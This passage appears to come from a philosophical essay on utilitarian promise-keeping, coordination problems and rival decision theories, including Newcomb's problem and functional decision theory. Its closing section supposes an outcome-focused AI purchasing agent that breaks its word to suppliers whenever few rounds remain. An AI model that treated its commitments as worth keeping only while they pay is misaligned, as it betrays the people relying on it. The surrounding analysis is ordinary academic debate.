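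Most people would regard the agreement itself as a reason to go, and so would expect each other at the courts. Act utilitarians recognize no such reason. Poof ought to go only if Whiff is likely to be there, and Whiff will be there only if she expects him. Piper generalizes Hodgson's point in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*. When an act is worth doing only if someone expects it, the agent needs to know what the other person expects, and the other person needs to know what the agent will do. Saying "I promise to come" does not help, because Whiff already knew that Poof would come if he expected her.

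Statements raise the same problem. Suppose an injured walker is equally likely to be on the left path or the right one, and a speaker on a hill can see which. She can shout one word to a hearer below, who has time to search only one path. Both gain 1 if he finds the walker and 0 if he does not. The table shows their expected value for each combination of habits.

| | Hearer believes the word | Hearer goes the opposite way | Hearer ignores the word |
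|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker tells the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Speaker says the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speaker picks a word at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three combinations are stable, meaning that neither person can do better by changing alone. In one, the speaker tells the truth and the hearer believes her. In another, she always says the opposite and he always reverses it, which works just as well. In the last, she picks words at random and he ignores them, so he finds the walker only half the time. Even then, each does what has the best consequences given what the other does. Act utilitarianism therefore permits them to be truthful but does not select truthfulness over the alternatives.

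### Can they expect the truth?

David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians to the premises in his description of the case. The hearer may also know, from elsewhere, that the speaker will be truthful. This is consistent with their both being rational utilitarians, and with each knowing that the other knows it, because telling the truth has the best consequences when the hearer believes it. So they may expect the truth and act on it.

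Lewis's reply refutes the claim that such people cannot communicate. But everything Hodgson stipulated is also consistent with the hearer knowing that the speaker always says the opposite of the truth. The hearer needs some evidence of whether the speaker habitually tells the truth or says the opposite, and cannot get it from knowing that the speaker is a utilitarian.

Lewis and Allan Gibbard both thought that precedent could give act utilitarians a reason to expect each other to keep an agreement. If two people have solved a similar problem before, by agreement or by luck, each has some reason to expect the other to solve the new one the same way. Whiff can then assign a higher probability to Poof's keeping their agreement, and she should go once it is above 0.375. Piper objects that this begs the question, since the precedents are regularities of conduct that the principle of utility could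 not have produced by itself. Piper also argues that a lucky meeting could not start a precedent, because the parties have no basis for reducing the problem to two options when, for all Whiff knows, Poof may walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand.

The charge of begging the question is fair against anyone who claims to derive truthfulness from the principle of utility alone. The point about headstands is less convincing, because two benevolent people who own rackets and have met at the courts on the last three Saturdays have some reason to expect to meet there again, whatever their moral theory. Hodgson's argument shows at most that act utilitarians need a shared history, as well as the principle of utility, to form such expectations.

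Peter Singer tried to break the tie between telling the truth and saying the opposite without relying on a history of truth-telling, by finding some small advantage in truthfulness. A small advantage would be enough. Suppose the hearer believes the speaker with probability *b*, does the opposite with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores her and picks between two options at random. The speaker succeeds with probability *b* + (1 − *b* − *r*)/2 if she tells the truth, and *r* + (1 − *b* − *r*)/2 if she says the opposite. The difference is *b* − *r*. If *b* is even slightly larger than *r*, she should always tell the truth, and a hearer who can work this out should always believe her.

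Singer expects such an advantage partly because a statement can usually be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose there are five paths and the hearer is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the speaker. A true statement would lead him to the correct path half the time. A false one would do so only if he disbelieved it and then chose the correct path from the other four, a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. With two paths, the advantage disappears, because a hearer who disbelieves "left" knows to go right. Singer suggests rephrasing such questions to allow more than two answers. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout replies that the extra answers may be so absurd that speaker and hearer would both disregard them, as with the answer that the moon is made of cheese.

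Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) raises a more serious difficulty. The easiest thing for the hearer to do is ignore what the speaker says, whereas Singer assumes that the hearer will take it as either true or false, and adds that taking it as true is a little easier. If the hearer ignores it, *b* and *r* are both 0, and the speaker gains nothing by telling the truth.

J. L. Mackie gave a more ordinary example. Two people are about to collide on a pavement, and one calls out "Go to your left!" Mackie thought the other would obey, since the caller obviously just wants to get past. Regan agrees that this would work on a real street, where people already use words to communicate. But he argues that in a world where nobody did, the other walker would have better reason to think the caller was making sounds because he liked how they felt in his throat than to think he was giving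 an instruction.

Regan thinks these replies refute Hodgson's claim that act utilitarians *cannot* use agreements, but the replies do not show that act utilitarians always can. Whether Whiff and Poof benefit from their agreement depends on other facts about them, including what they are used to.

### Can they build up a practice?

Singer also argued that telling the truth and keeping promises help to maintain useful practices, which gives act utilitarians a reason to do both. Hodgson had already objected that people who made a habit of either would be partly rejecting act utilitarianism, because they would have resolved not to apply it to those acts. But if keeping a promise strengthens the practice enough to be worth the trouble, it is right by the act utilitarian's own criterion. Hodgson's objection holds only for habits that persist when an act does more harm than good, even counting its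 effects on the practice.

Whether Whiff should keep the agreement depends largely on whether other people generally keep theirs. If she goes to the courts and Poof does not, the outcome is worth 6 less than if she had also stayed at home. Where people generally keep agreements, her example may prevent enough damage to the practice to make up for this loss. Where they generally ignore them, hardly anyone will notice that she kept hers, and Regan concludes that she should stay at home. Act utilitarians therefore have reason to maintain an existing practice of keeping agreements, but may have no reason to start one.

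Truthfulness is easier to start. If the hearer ignores the speaker, she loses nothing by shouting the correct word, because he will find the walker half the time whatever she shouts. If he keeps track of her words, he may notice that they match the facts.

Norbert Hoerster suggested that Whiff should consider keeping all her agreements, not just this one. He recognized that this might convince her friends but not strangers she deals with once. Regan adds that Whiff cannot make her later decisions now. If she expects to break her later agreements, keeping this one may achieve nothing, so she faces a coordination problem with herself much like the one Ainslie describes.

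Hodgson also argued that people who know someone is an act utilitarian would not learn what to expect from his conduct. A hypothetical utilitarian dictator, Rex, punishes offenders only to deter later offences. On the last occasion when he could punish anyone, he will not, because no later offences remain to be deterred. Everyone knows this, so punishing on the occasion before cannot make them expect punishment on the last one. So he will not punish then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier occasion, back to the first, as in Ainslie's lecture game.

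According to Regan, this argument tacitly assumes that people's expectations stay the same whatever Rex does. If they did, punishment would be pointless, and Rex would be right to avoid it. But if punishing one thief makes the next thief more nervous, punishment can have good effects and Rex can justify it. He can even announce that he is an act utilitarian, explain that people's expectations respond to his conduct, and warn them that he will therefore punish. People generally learn what to expect of others by watching them, and Hodgson gives no reason why this would not hold for a utilitarian.

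### Asking what we should do

It may seem that Whiff can solve the tennis problem just by thinking about the kind of person Poof is. He always does the right thing, which is to go if she goes and stay at home if she stays. So he will do whatever she does, and she should go.

This reasoning works if Poof can see what Whiff has done before he chooses, but fails if they choose at the same time. Regan points out that Whiff may assume that Poof will do right in the circumstances, but not that he would have matched her whatever she did. If each were certain to match the other, each choice would have to both determine the other and result from it. Even if they could read each other's minds perfectly, each would see only that the other was waiting.

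Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates the difficulty with two footballers who must choose left or right at the same moment, one to pass and the other to run. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Their coach tells them both to choose right. One player objects that right is best for him only if his teammate also chooses it, and that the coach has given the teammate no better reason to do so than he has given him. The coach is answering "What should *we* do?", while the player is asking what *he* should do given what he expects his teammate to do. Hodgson was the first to notice that such games are puzzling, and Sugden counts him among the founders of "team reasoning", in which people first look for the best combination of acts and then do their own part in it.

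Regan built a moral theory, co-operative utilitarianism, on a similar idea. Each person identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, then does her part in the group's best plan, given how everyone outside the group behaves. If Whiff and Poof both follow this theory and recognize each other as cooperators, they meet at the courts. If Whiff sees that Poof is unwilling to cooperate, she stays at home.

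Critics have suspected a circle here too, since each person has to find out who is cooperating before she can cooperate. Regan spends much of the book arguing that the circle is harmless. He also thinks that some defenders of act utilitarianism, including Mackie, have recommended co-operative utilitarianism without realizing it. But the two theories differ when Whiff and Poof both stay at home. Each has acted rightly according to act utilitarianism, whereas two cooperators who knew about each other would have failed to carry out the best plan.

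Telling the truth to a believer and saying the opposite to a reverser are equally good plans on the hill, so co-operative utilitarianism doesn't decide between them. Two utilitarians who speak English have an excellent clue for choosing the truthful plan, because "left" already means left. Schelling called such an obvious solution a focal point. In Sugden's account of Schelling's view, people who need to coordinate are rational to follow any clue they both recognize, even if it has no other merit.

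Neither the tennis case nor the hill case requires anyone to do a locally worse act. Once Whiff expects Poof at the courts, going is the best thing she can do by her own criterion. The stranded driver, by contrast, knows exactly what the stranger expected and would still do better to keep the money.

### A promise to the dying

Utilitarians can be in the driver's position too. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) recounts a case from W. D. Ross in which a man promises a dying friend to give the friend's property to a certain heir. The heir doesn't know about the promise, and somebody else would make better use of the property. Ross thought an honest man would keep the promise anyway.

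Suppose the property would do 100 units of good if the heir got it and 110 if the other person did, and that the dying man's peace of mind is worth 50 units.

| The man who promises | Is his friend reassured? | Who gets the property? | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian, and his friend knows it | No | The other person | 110 |
| Trustworthy | Yes | The heir | 150 |
| Act utilitarian whom his friend mistakenly trusts | Yes | The other person | 160 |

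The table has the same structure as the driver's, but its figures measure everyone's good. If the dying man would see through an insincere promise with probability *p*, the act utilitarian can expect 160 − 50*p*. By the same calculation as in the desert, being trustworthy is better when *p* is above 0.2.

After the death, keeping the promise does 10 less good than breaking it. Team reasoning doesn't help, because the friend has already gained his peace of mind and can no longer take part in any plan. The man who promised knows that breaking the promise is better by his own criterion, and his friend could have foreseen this.

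Some utilitarians accept that he should break the promise. According to Liberman, Singer favours habits of telling the truth and keeping promises, with exceptions whenever following them would clearly do more harm than good, and Jan Narveson thinks most people would not bother with a promise once the other person had stopped caring about it. *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1956) treats "keep promises" as a rule of thumb that saves people from estimating consequences at every step. Such a rule is therefore no use to someone who has already estimated the consequences and is sure of the result.

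Others argue that cases like Ross's hardly ever occur. Sidgwick thought it so important that people can rely on one another that almost no advantage could outweigh the harm of breaking a definite promise. People also misjudge what is best when they stand to gain, and are often wrong about what will stay secret. If breaking a promise would do 10 units of good if it stayed secret and 50 units of net harm if discovered, it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1/6. A cautious utilitarian will therefore keep most promises. But when a promise is made at a deathbed without witnesses, the chance of discovery may be close to zero.

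Another reply, which Liberman attributes to Páll Árdal, is that dying people are happier if others generally keep promises made to them. Liberman finds this inadequate because it will not cover every case. A secret breach does not change what the next dying man believes, but he would worry if he learned that his friend approves of secret breaches. The damage comes from people knowing the utilitarian's criterion, so the utilitarian cannot prevent it by choosing carefully which promises to break.

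Liberman's own counterexample involves a passenger on a delayed plane who promises a stranger that she will write a bad review of the airline. The stranger will never check, and writing the review would only waste a few minutes of the passenger's time. Liberman thinks she has at least a weak obligation to write it, but admits that a committed consequentialist may not share this intuition. The argument from the dying man does not depend on this intuition, because even a utilitarian who gives promises no weight in themselves has to count the difference between 150 and 110 as a loss.

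Alastair Norcross defends act utilitarianism by appealing to dispositions. In his example, John promises his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue of little value to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it, and selling would do more good. Norcross suggests that if John had been able to bring himself to sell it, he would have been less committed to keeping promises, and might have done less good over his life. Liberman replies that keeping the promise is still wrong on this view, and the critics deny that it is wrong. John is in the same position as Clare, who acts wrongly out of a love that it would be wrong for her to lose.

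A consequentialist could avoid the conflict by changing what counts as a good outcome. Philip Pettit has suggested that keeping a promise might be good in itself. If it were worth more than 10 units, giving the property to the heir would be best, and the dying man could trust a friend who held this view. Peter Railton objects that consequentialists are supposed to explain moral goods such as loyalty in terms of non-moral ones such as pleasure, and that they cannot do so if they assume the value of promise-keeping. The revision also doesn't help a utilitarian who counts only welfare. He would still need a disposition that sometimes makes him act against his criterion, or his friend would have good reason to doubt him.

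### Can a consequentialist give himself a side constraint?

Some consequentialists have proposed this. They compare two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Neither would kill a healthy patient to save several others. The first finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable, while the second refrains because he thinks the risk of discovery, and the damage it would do, are too great. Most patients would choose the first, because the second might someday miscalculate, or might correctly conclude that in a particular case nobody would find out.

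If the calculating surgeon wants patients, he has a consequentialist reason to adopt a side constraint, a rule he will not break merely because breaking it would have better results. He can remain a consequentialist about everything else. How many constraints he should adopt depends on how much trust each one earns him and how often it would stop him from doing what is best.

The proposal requires the change to be nearly irrevocable. The surgeon has to feel deeply that killing a patient is wrong, because his patients gain little if he would drop the constraint whenever he saw a good enough consequentialist reason. Supporters of the proposal allow that a reversible change may sometimes be better because it has fewer drawbacks, provided that only something out of the ordinary would reverse it.

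A patient with a sore knee worries that the surgeon might kill him to save five people, but he is unlikely to worry about what the surgeon would do to save a million. A constraint with an exception only for catastrophes could therefore earn nearly all the trust of an absolute one while avoiding its worst results. But the exception has to be part of the constraint from the beginning, because a surgeon who can add exceptions as he goes along is back to deciding case by case.

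Readers of the proposal doubted that anyone could carry it out. One asked why a consequentialist would not just pretend to have the constraint, since he would act the same way nearly always and keep his freedom for the rare exception. The reply was that people are partly transparent and their views tend to come out in conversation. Someone who regards a lie as wrong in itself may respond to it with anger, while a consequentialist shows only measured disapproval. But a consequentialist might also be sincerely outraged by the harm a lie does, so anger is weak evidence that someone has the constraint.

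Another objection, familiar from Pascal's wager, was that nobody can make such a change at will. The proposal is to rely on common-sense moral intuitions, or at least not override them, but this does not explain how to make a lasting change. If the surgeon could acquire his constraint only by ceasing to believe his theory, the theory would be partly self-effacing.

The task may be easier than these objections suggest, because most consequentialists learned to feel that lying and breaking promises are wrong as children, before they read any philosophy. They already have the aversion, so they only have to avoid arguing themselves out of it, which is more like keeping a resolution than choosing a belief.

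But a person who protects his aversion because it makes others trust him still remembers why he protects it. At the deathbed, after his friend has died, he can see that nobody's trust now depends on what he does. If he asks whether the aversion is still worth obeying, his theory clearly implies that it isn't, even though his friend was counting on him to obey it. His friend could trust him only if he was unlikely to ask, or if he had come to care about the promise for its own sake.

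## Does choosing policies instead of acts remove the problem?

The driver at his door and the friend after the deathbed have the same difficulty, because each judges an act only by what it can still achieve. Some decision theorists propose that an agent should instead work out which policy would give the best results if he followed it, and then do what it requires. If they are right, the driver can rationally pay without changing his preferences or handing over a keepsake. Their theories grew out of a puzzle about prediction.

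### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

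Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each act by what it would cause. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If it is full with probability *x*, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*x* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*x* + 1,000. She therefore takes both, whatever *x* is, and usually finds the opaque box empty.

Under evidential decision theory, she judges each act by the results she would expect if she learned that she had done it. Learning that she had taken only the opaque box would make her 99% sure that it was full, so this act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

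*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reaches the same answer differently. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed function that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A functional agent asks what would happen if this function returned a different act. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's function, the prediction will match the agent's choice. The functional agent therefore imagines that the box is full if she takes only that one and empty if she takes both. She arrives at the same $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

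Functional and evidential agents differ when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the usual account, an evidential agent won't smoke, because smoking would be bad news about her health. A functional agent smokes, since the lesion does not depend on how she decides. But she would treat her own repeated decisions as linked. If Ainslie's drinker will reason exactly the same way every evening, a functional version of him can count all the evenings together even if tonight's choice doesn't influence the later ones.

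Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. Before using any observation, the agent calculates the expected utility of every policy *f*:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a way the world might go, M(*f*, *E*) is how likely *E* is if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is the value of *E*. The agent selects the policy with the highest total, then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their own theory that selects whole policies, though they think this matters only in some multi-agent problems.

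### The driver under each theory

In the earlier calculation, the stranger believed every honest promise and saw through some false ones. Suppose now that he can also doubt an honest promise. He judges the driver's character correctly with probability *p*, and offers a ride only if he thinks the driver would pay. The ride is still worth 1,000 and the payment still costs 100.

A driver who would pay gets the ride when the stranger reads him correctly, so his expected gain is 900*p*. A driver who would keep the money gets the ride only when the stranger misreads him, so his expected gain is 1,000(1 − *p*). Paying is the better policy when *p* is above 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53. The earlier threshold was 0.1 because the stranger always believed an honest driver in that case. If *p* is 0.9, the policy of paying is worth 810 and the policy of keeping the money is worth 100.

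Once he is home, a causal driver compares 900 for paying with 1,000 for keeping the money, and keeps it. An evidential driver also keeps it, because he already knows he got the ride and paying would not make that any more likely. A functional driver asks what would happen if his decision function returned "keep" whenever he found himself at home. The stranger would probably have foreseen this and driven on, so the driver values keeping the money at 100 and paying at 810, and he pays. An updateless driver also pays. He judges the policies as if he did not yet know whether he would get home, and uses the fact that he arrived only to determine which part of the best policy applies.

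The evidential driver would act differently if he had to choose before learning what the stranger had decided. Suppose the stranger has made up his mind but not yet announced it, and the driver must secretly authorize or refuse a payment that will go through only if he gets home. Authorizing the payment would be evidence that the stranger has decided to help, so the evidential driver authorizes it. A causal driver refuses, because he cannot affect a decision the stranger has already made. The table gives the results when *p* is 0.9.

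| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Authorizes payment before he knows | Pays once he is home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | No | No |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Yes | No |
| Functional | Takes one box | Yes | Yes |
| Updateless | Takes one box | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the driver's problem with a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can see the million, which the predictor put there because she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Many people would pay the stranger but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the stories are told, and mention that the driver's story has moral overtones. Those overtones may fully explain the difference, since the stranger has a claim to his 100 and nobody has a claim to the $1,000.

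### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose the causal driver could rewrite his own decision procedure in the desert, before the stranger looks at him. Rewriting it would change what the stranger sees. With *p* at 0.9, becoming someone who pays is worth 810 and staying the same is worth 100, so causal decision theory implies that he should rewrite himself.

But he would not turn himself into a functional agent. Suppose he rewrites himself on Monday and meets two strangers later in the week. One judges him by his face on Tuesday, and the other relies on a report that a very good judge of character wrote on Sunday. The rewriting can affect Tuesday's judgement but not Sunday's report. If the report gives him a chance *r* of a ride, becoming someone who pays the second stranger is worth 900*r*, while remaining someone who keeps the money is worth 1,000*r*. So on Monday he gives himself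 a rule to pay only people whose judgement the rewriting could have influenced. If Sunday's judge foresaw this, the second stranger will leave him in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use, and they object that causal decision theory recommends that agents abandon it for future problems. They also find it wasteful to need a separate act of commitment, which takes foresight and may use up resources, when a functional agent can do what it would have committed itself to do. Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory recommends its own abandonment but don't see this as a fault. Parfit's defence of S supports them, since a theory need not be false just because it recommends a disposition to act against it.

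### Binding oneself

Such trouble can also arise without prediction. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a case from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and her place in Eden is worth 10. She loses her place if she accepts infinitely many pieces.

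Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting any one piece gives her a little more apple and cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She therefore accepts every piece, gaining 1 for the apple and losing 10 for her expulsion from Eden, which leaves her with −9. If she could irrevocably bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

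Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is not irrational and that standard decision theory is not at fault. On their view, she merely lacks a very useful ability, that of binding herself. Meacham rejects the general principle he draws from this defence, that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that a theory's success there does not excuse its failure when those options are missing. The excuse would be reasonable if no theory could help an agent who lacked them, but Meacham constructs one that does.

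Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She evaluates each complete strategy by her initial beliefs and values:

value of a strategy = Σ (initial probability of an outcome, given the strategy) × (initial value of the outcome)

She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Eve may stop after 100 pieces. The driver pays if *p* is above 0.53, even if he never thought about rides or promises before his car broke down. Meacham stresses that the theory requires no willpower or earlier commitment, unlike the proposals of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman.

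He presents cohesive decision theory as a serious option without insisting that it is correct, and notes some drawbacks. For example, it tells an alcoholic to go to a bar even though she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. The naive chooser made this mistake when she went to the party. Choosing the best policy is therefore good advice only for agents who will follow that policy.

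In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent could bind herself before the prediction to take one box. But he denies that she would later *decide* to take it, since she would be carrying out a plan like an automaton. If he is right, the fact that it is rational to bind oneself to pay does not show that it is rational to decide to pay.

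### Accepting a known loss

In another post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone whose life will be ruined unless he pays a blackmailer $1. He is certain that he will never be blackmailed again, so refusing would not deter anyone. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and avoiding it is no longer an option.

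Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in a case with higher stakes. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, and she runs it only if she expects the victim to pay. If there is a probability *e* that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, the policy of refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average. This is better than always paying $1,000 as long as *e* is below 0.001. An agent who follows functional decision theory then refuses even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her.

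*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the most extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her behaviour again.

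According to functional decision theory, she should take the left box. An agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb there, while an agent with the other policy always pays $100. The policy of taking the left box is better unless she values her life at more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that when an agent knows exactly what each act will bring, she should choose the act with the best result. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.

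The principle also implies that the driver should keep his 100, so it cannot settle the dispute about him without assuming the answer. A reply to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* calls the bomb case similar to the driver's. But the driver at his door has benefited from being someone who pays, and is still 900 better off for it after paying. The agent facing the bomb has only lost by being someone who would take the left box, because she is the rare person whose behaviour the predictor got wrong. Someone could therefore think it rational to pay the stranger and irrational to take the left box and burn. Functional decision theory does not allow this distinction, since only the average result of the policy counts.

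### Do policy choosers do better?

A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that cases in which functional agents lose are impossible if predictors are perfect, and rare if predictors are merely good. The commenter adds that functional agents do better on average across everyone who might face the blackmailer. Schwarz replies that his cases all involve fallible predictors. He grants that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks a better test is to compare how the theories do in many different decision problems, however an agent came to face them. He admits that he cannot prove this. The choice between these tests depends on whether dispositions or acts should be evaluated, which is the point in dispute, so neither side can use its own test as neutral evidence.

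Even the claim about averages depends on which problems an agent meets. In a variation that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this variation, so those who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. They claim that functional agents do at least as well as their rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. The outcome in Newcomb's Revenge depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's original problem, since each predictor rewards a disposition. The distinction is clearer than he allows, but it does not show that a theory of rationality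 should be judged only by fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

A commenter on Schwarz's later post offers a more practical reply, that people often reward trustworthiness and hardly ever reward untrustworthiness. This seems right, and it supports being someone who pays. Schwarz answers that real people already care about integrity and about each other. An agent with these concerns can keep a promise under causal decision theory, as MacIntosh's driver does.

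### What counts as the same rule?

A functional driver pays only if the stranger's judgement depends on the driver's decision function. Suppose the stranger instead relies on the driver's club badge, because 90% of the club's members pay. The driver would be wearing the badge whatever his function's output, so he treats it like the smoker's lesion and keeps the money. His choice therefore depends on how the stranger reached the judgement as well as on how accurate it is.

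MacAskill argues that most real predictions resemble the badge. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Many cases fall between such a crude guide and a perfect simulation, and at some point a tiny change in the predictor would reverse what a functional agent should do.

He also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines are doing different calculations if the minus sign has its usual meaning there, but the same one if people there use it to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct.

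Another difficulty is that a function can return only what it does return. Imagining that the driver's function returns "keep" when it really returns "pay" is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement, so it would follow both that the stranger drove on and that he did not. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that people already think about how others predict them. But they say that working out what depends on a function's output is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

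Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that one is the kind of agent who would choose a certain act. This is possible, and it suits the driver, whose character causes the blush that the stranger sees. It also means that the agent counts only the effects of his own disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares count the effects of everyone who uses the same function, which leads to a strange result in another of Schwarz's cases. A man who follows functional decision theory knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the function had returned "no children", he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so he has children. Someone in his position who follows causal decision theory has none and is happier.

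### The standpoint for judging policies

Paying is the best policy when judged from the desert, but not when judged from the doorstep. A policy theory needs a reason to prefer the earlier standpoint, and a reason not to go back even further.

Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, makes it harder to avoid choosing a standpoint. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her 100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the 100. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450. *Updateless Decision Theory* reports that causal and evidential agents would agree to pay if asked before the toss but would refuse once the coin had landed tails. An updateless agent pays, though it will never gain anything by doing so.

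If the agent's initial probability for heads was *h*, paying is the better policy when 1,000*h* exceeds 100(1 − *h*), that is, when *h* is above 1/11. Two agents may now agree on every fact, including that the coin landed tails, and still act differently because one initially gave heads a 5% chance and the other 50%.

Meacham considers several candidates for the initial beliefs. Using a person's first actual beliefs seems arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in her situation. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to start with the same beliefs, so this does not yet settle what the agent should do. One complaint is that she should act on what she believes now. Meacham replies that her strategy already accounts for what she has learned, since it prescribes different acts for different evidence. This is true,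 but the driver has learned that he is safely home, and the strategy does not let him use that fact as he would like.

The standpoint from which an agent judges strategies also matters for causal versions of the theory. If she judges them from her birth, she still cannot influence a prediction made before then. A causal version of cohesive decision theory would then have a cut-off date, like the one in the case of the driver who rewrote himself on Monday.

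### Gauthier's claim in another form

Schwarz notes that functional decision theory closely resembles Gauthier's *Morals by agreement*, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory. Like Gauthier, they hold that an act can be rational because it belongs to the best policy, even when the agent could now do better by departing from it. They add a method of calculation and drop the requirement that the agent adopted the policy beforehand.

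Functional decision theory is closest to the view of deterrence that Gauthier held in 1984. Suppose that an attack would do a nation 100 units of harm, that retaliating would do it another 50, and that an enemy who foresees retaliation attacks with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. The expected harm is 0.02 × 150 = 3 under a policy of retaliating and 0.2 × 100 = 20 under a policy of holding back. A nation that follows the theory therefore retaliates if the enemy attacks anyway. By the same reasoning, Parfit's threat-ignorer should die rather than give up the coconut if such lapses by the other man are rare enough. Gauthier later revised his principle to avoid such results.

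The driver's payment is not a locally worse act by the functional criterion, because he compares 810 with 100. In that sense the problem disappears, but only because he has exchanged one criterion for another. By S, he still gives up 100 for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the new criterion mainly by claiming that agents who use it get more of what they want. Parfit's answer to Gauthier applies here too, since a useful belief about rationality may be false.

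Yudkowsky and Soares do have an argument that does not depend on usefulness. A causal agent who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor thinks that she would have left with nothing if she had taken one. She is imagining a mistake by a predictor that she knows never makes one. This criticism is fair when she cannot see into the opaque box, but it is much weaker at the driver's door, where a functional driver values keeping the money at 100 only by imagining that he is probably still in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that both theories require agents to imagine impossible things and that the difference is practical, because functional agents get rich, but this response is the argument from usefulness again.

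*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that the intuition behind these theories comes from something outside decision theory, such as cooperation with one's past self. The driver would then pay partly out of loyalty to his past self in the desert. But his past self wanted only to get home, which he has now done. Levy made a similar point about promises to oneself. A follower of S would need some further reason to be loyal.

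Policy theories therefore state Gauthier's claim more precisely but do not prove it. Someone designing an agent may not need the proof, because they can choose the decision procedure they expect to work best. But an agent that judges its own acts by their outcomes can still ask why it should follow that procedure now.

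## Would an outcome-focused AI keep such a disposition or reopen it?

An agent that keeps reconsidering whether to follow its policy can lose all the policy's benefits. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a firm and will deal with the same suppliers for 20 rounds. At each step, it chooses the act with the best future outcomes. The suppliers give it terms worth 30 in every round in which they expect it to keep its word. Occasionally, keeping its word costs 100. If it ever breaks its word, nobody will trust it again.

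Suppose an agent faces a hard case and expects no others. Keeping its word loses the agent 100 but preserves 30 for each remaining round. It keeps its word if four or more rounds remain, since that preserves at least 120, and breaks it if three or fewer remain, since keeping it would preserve at most 90.

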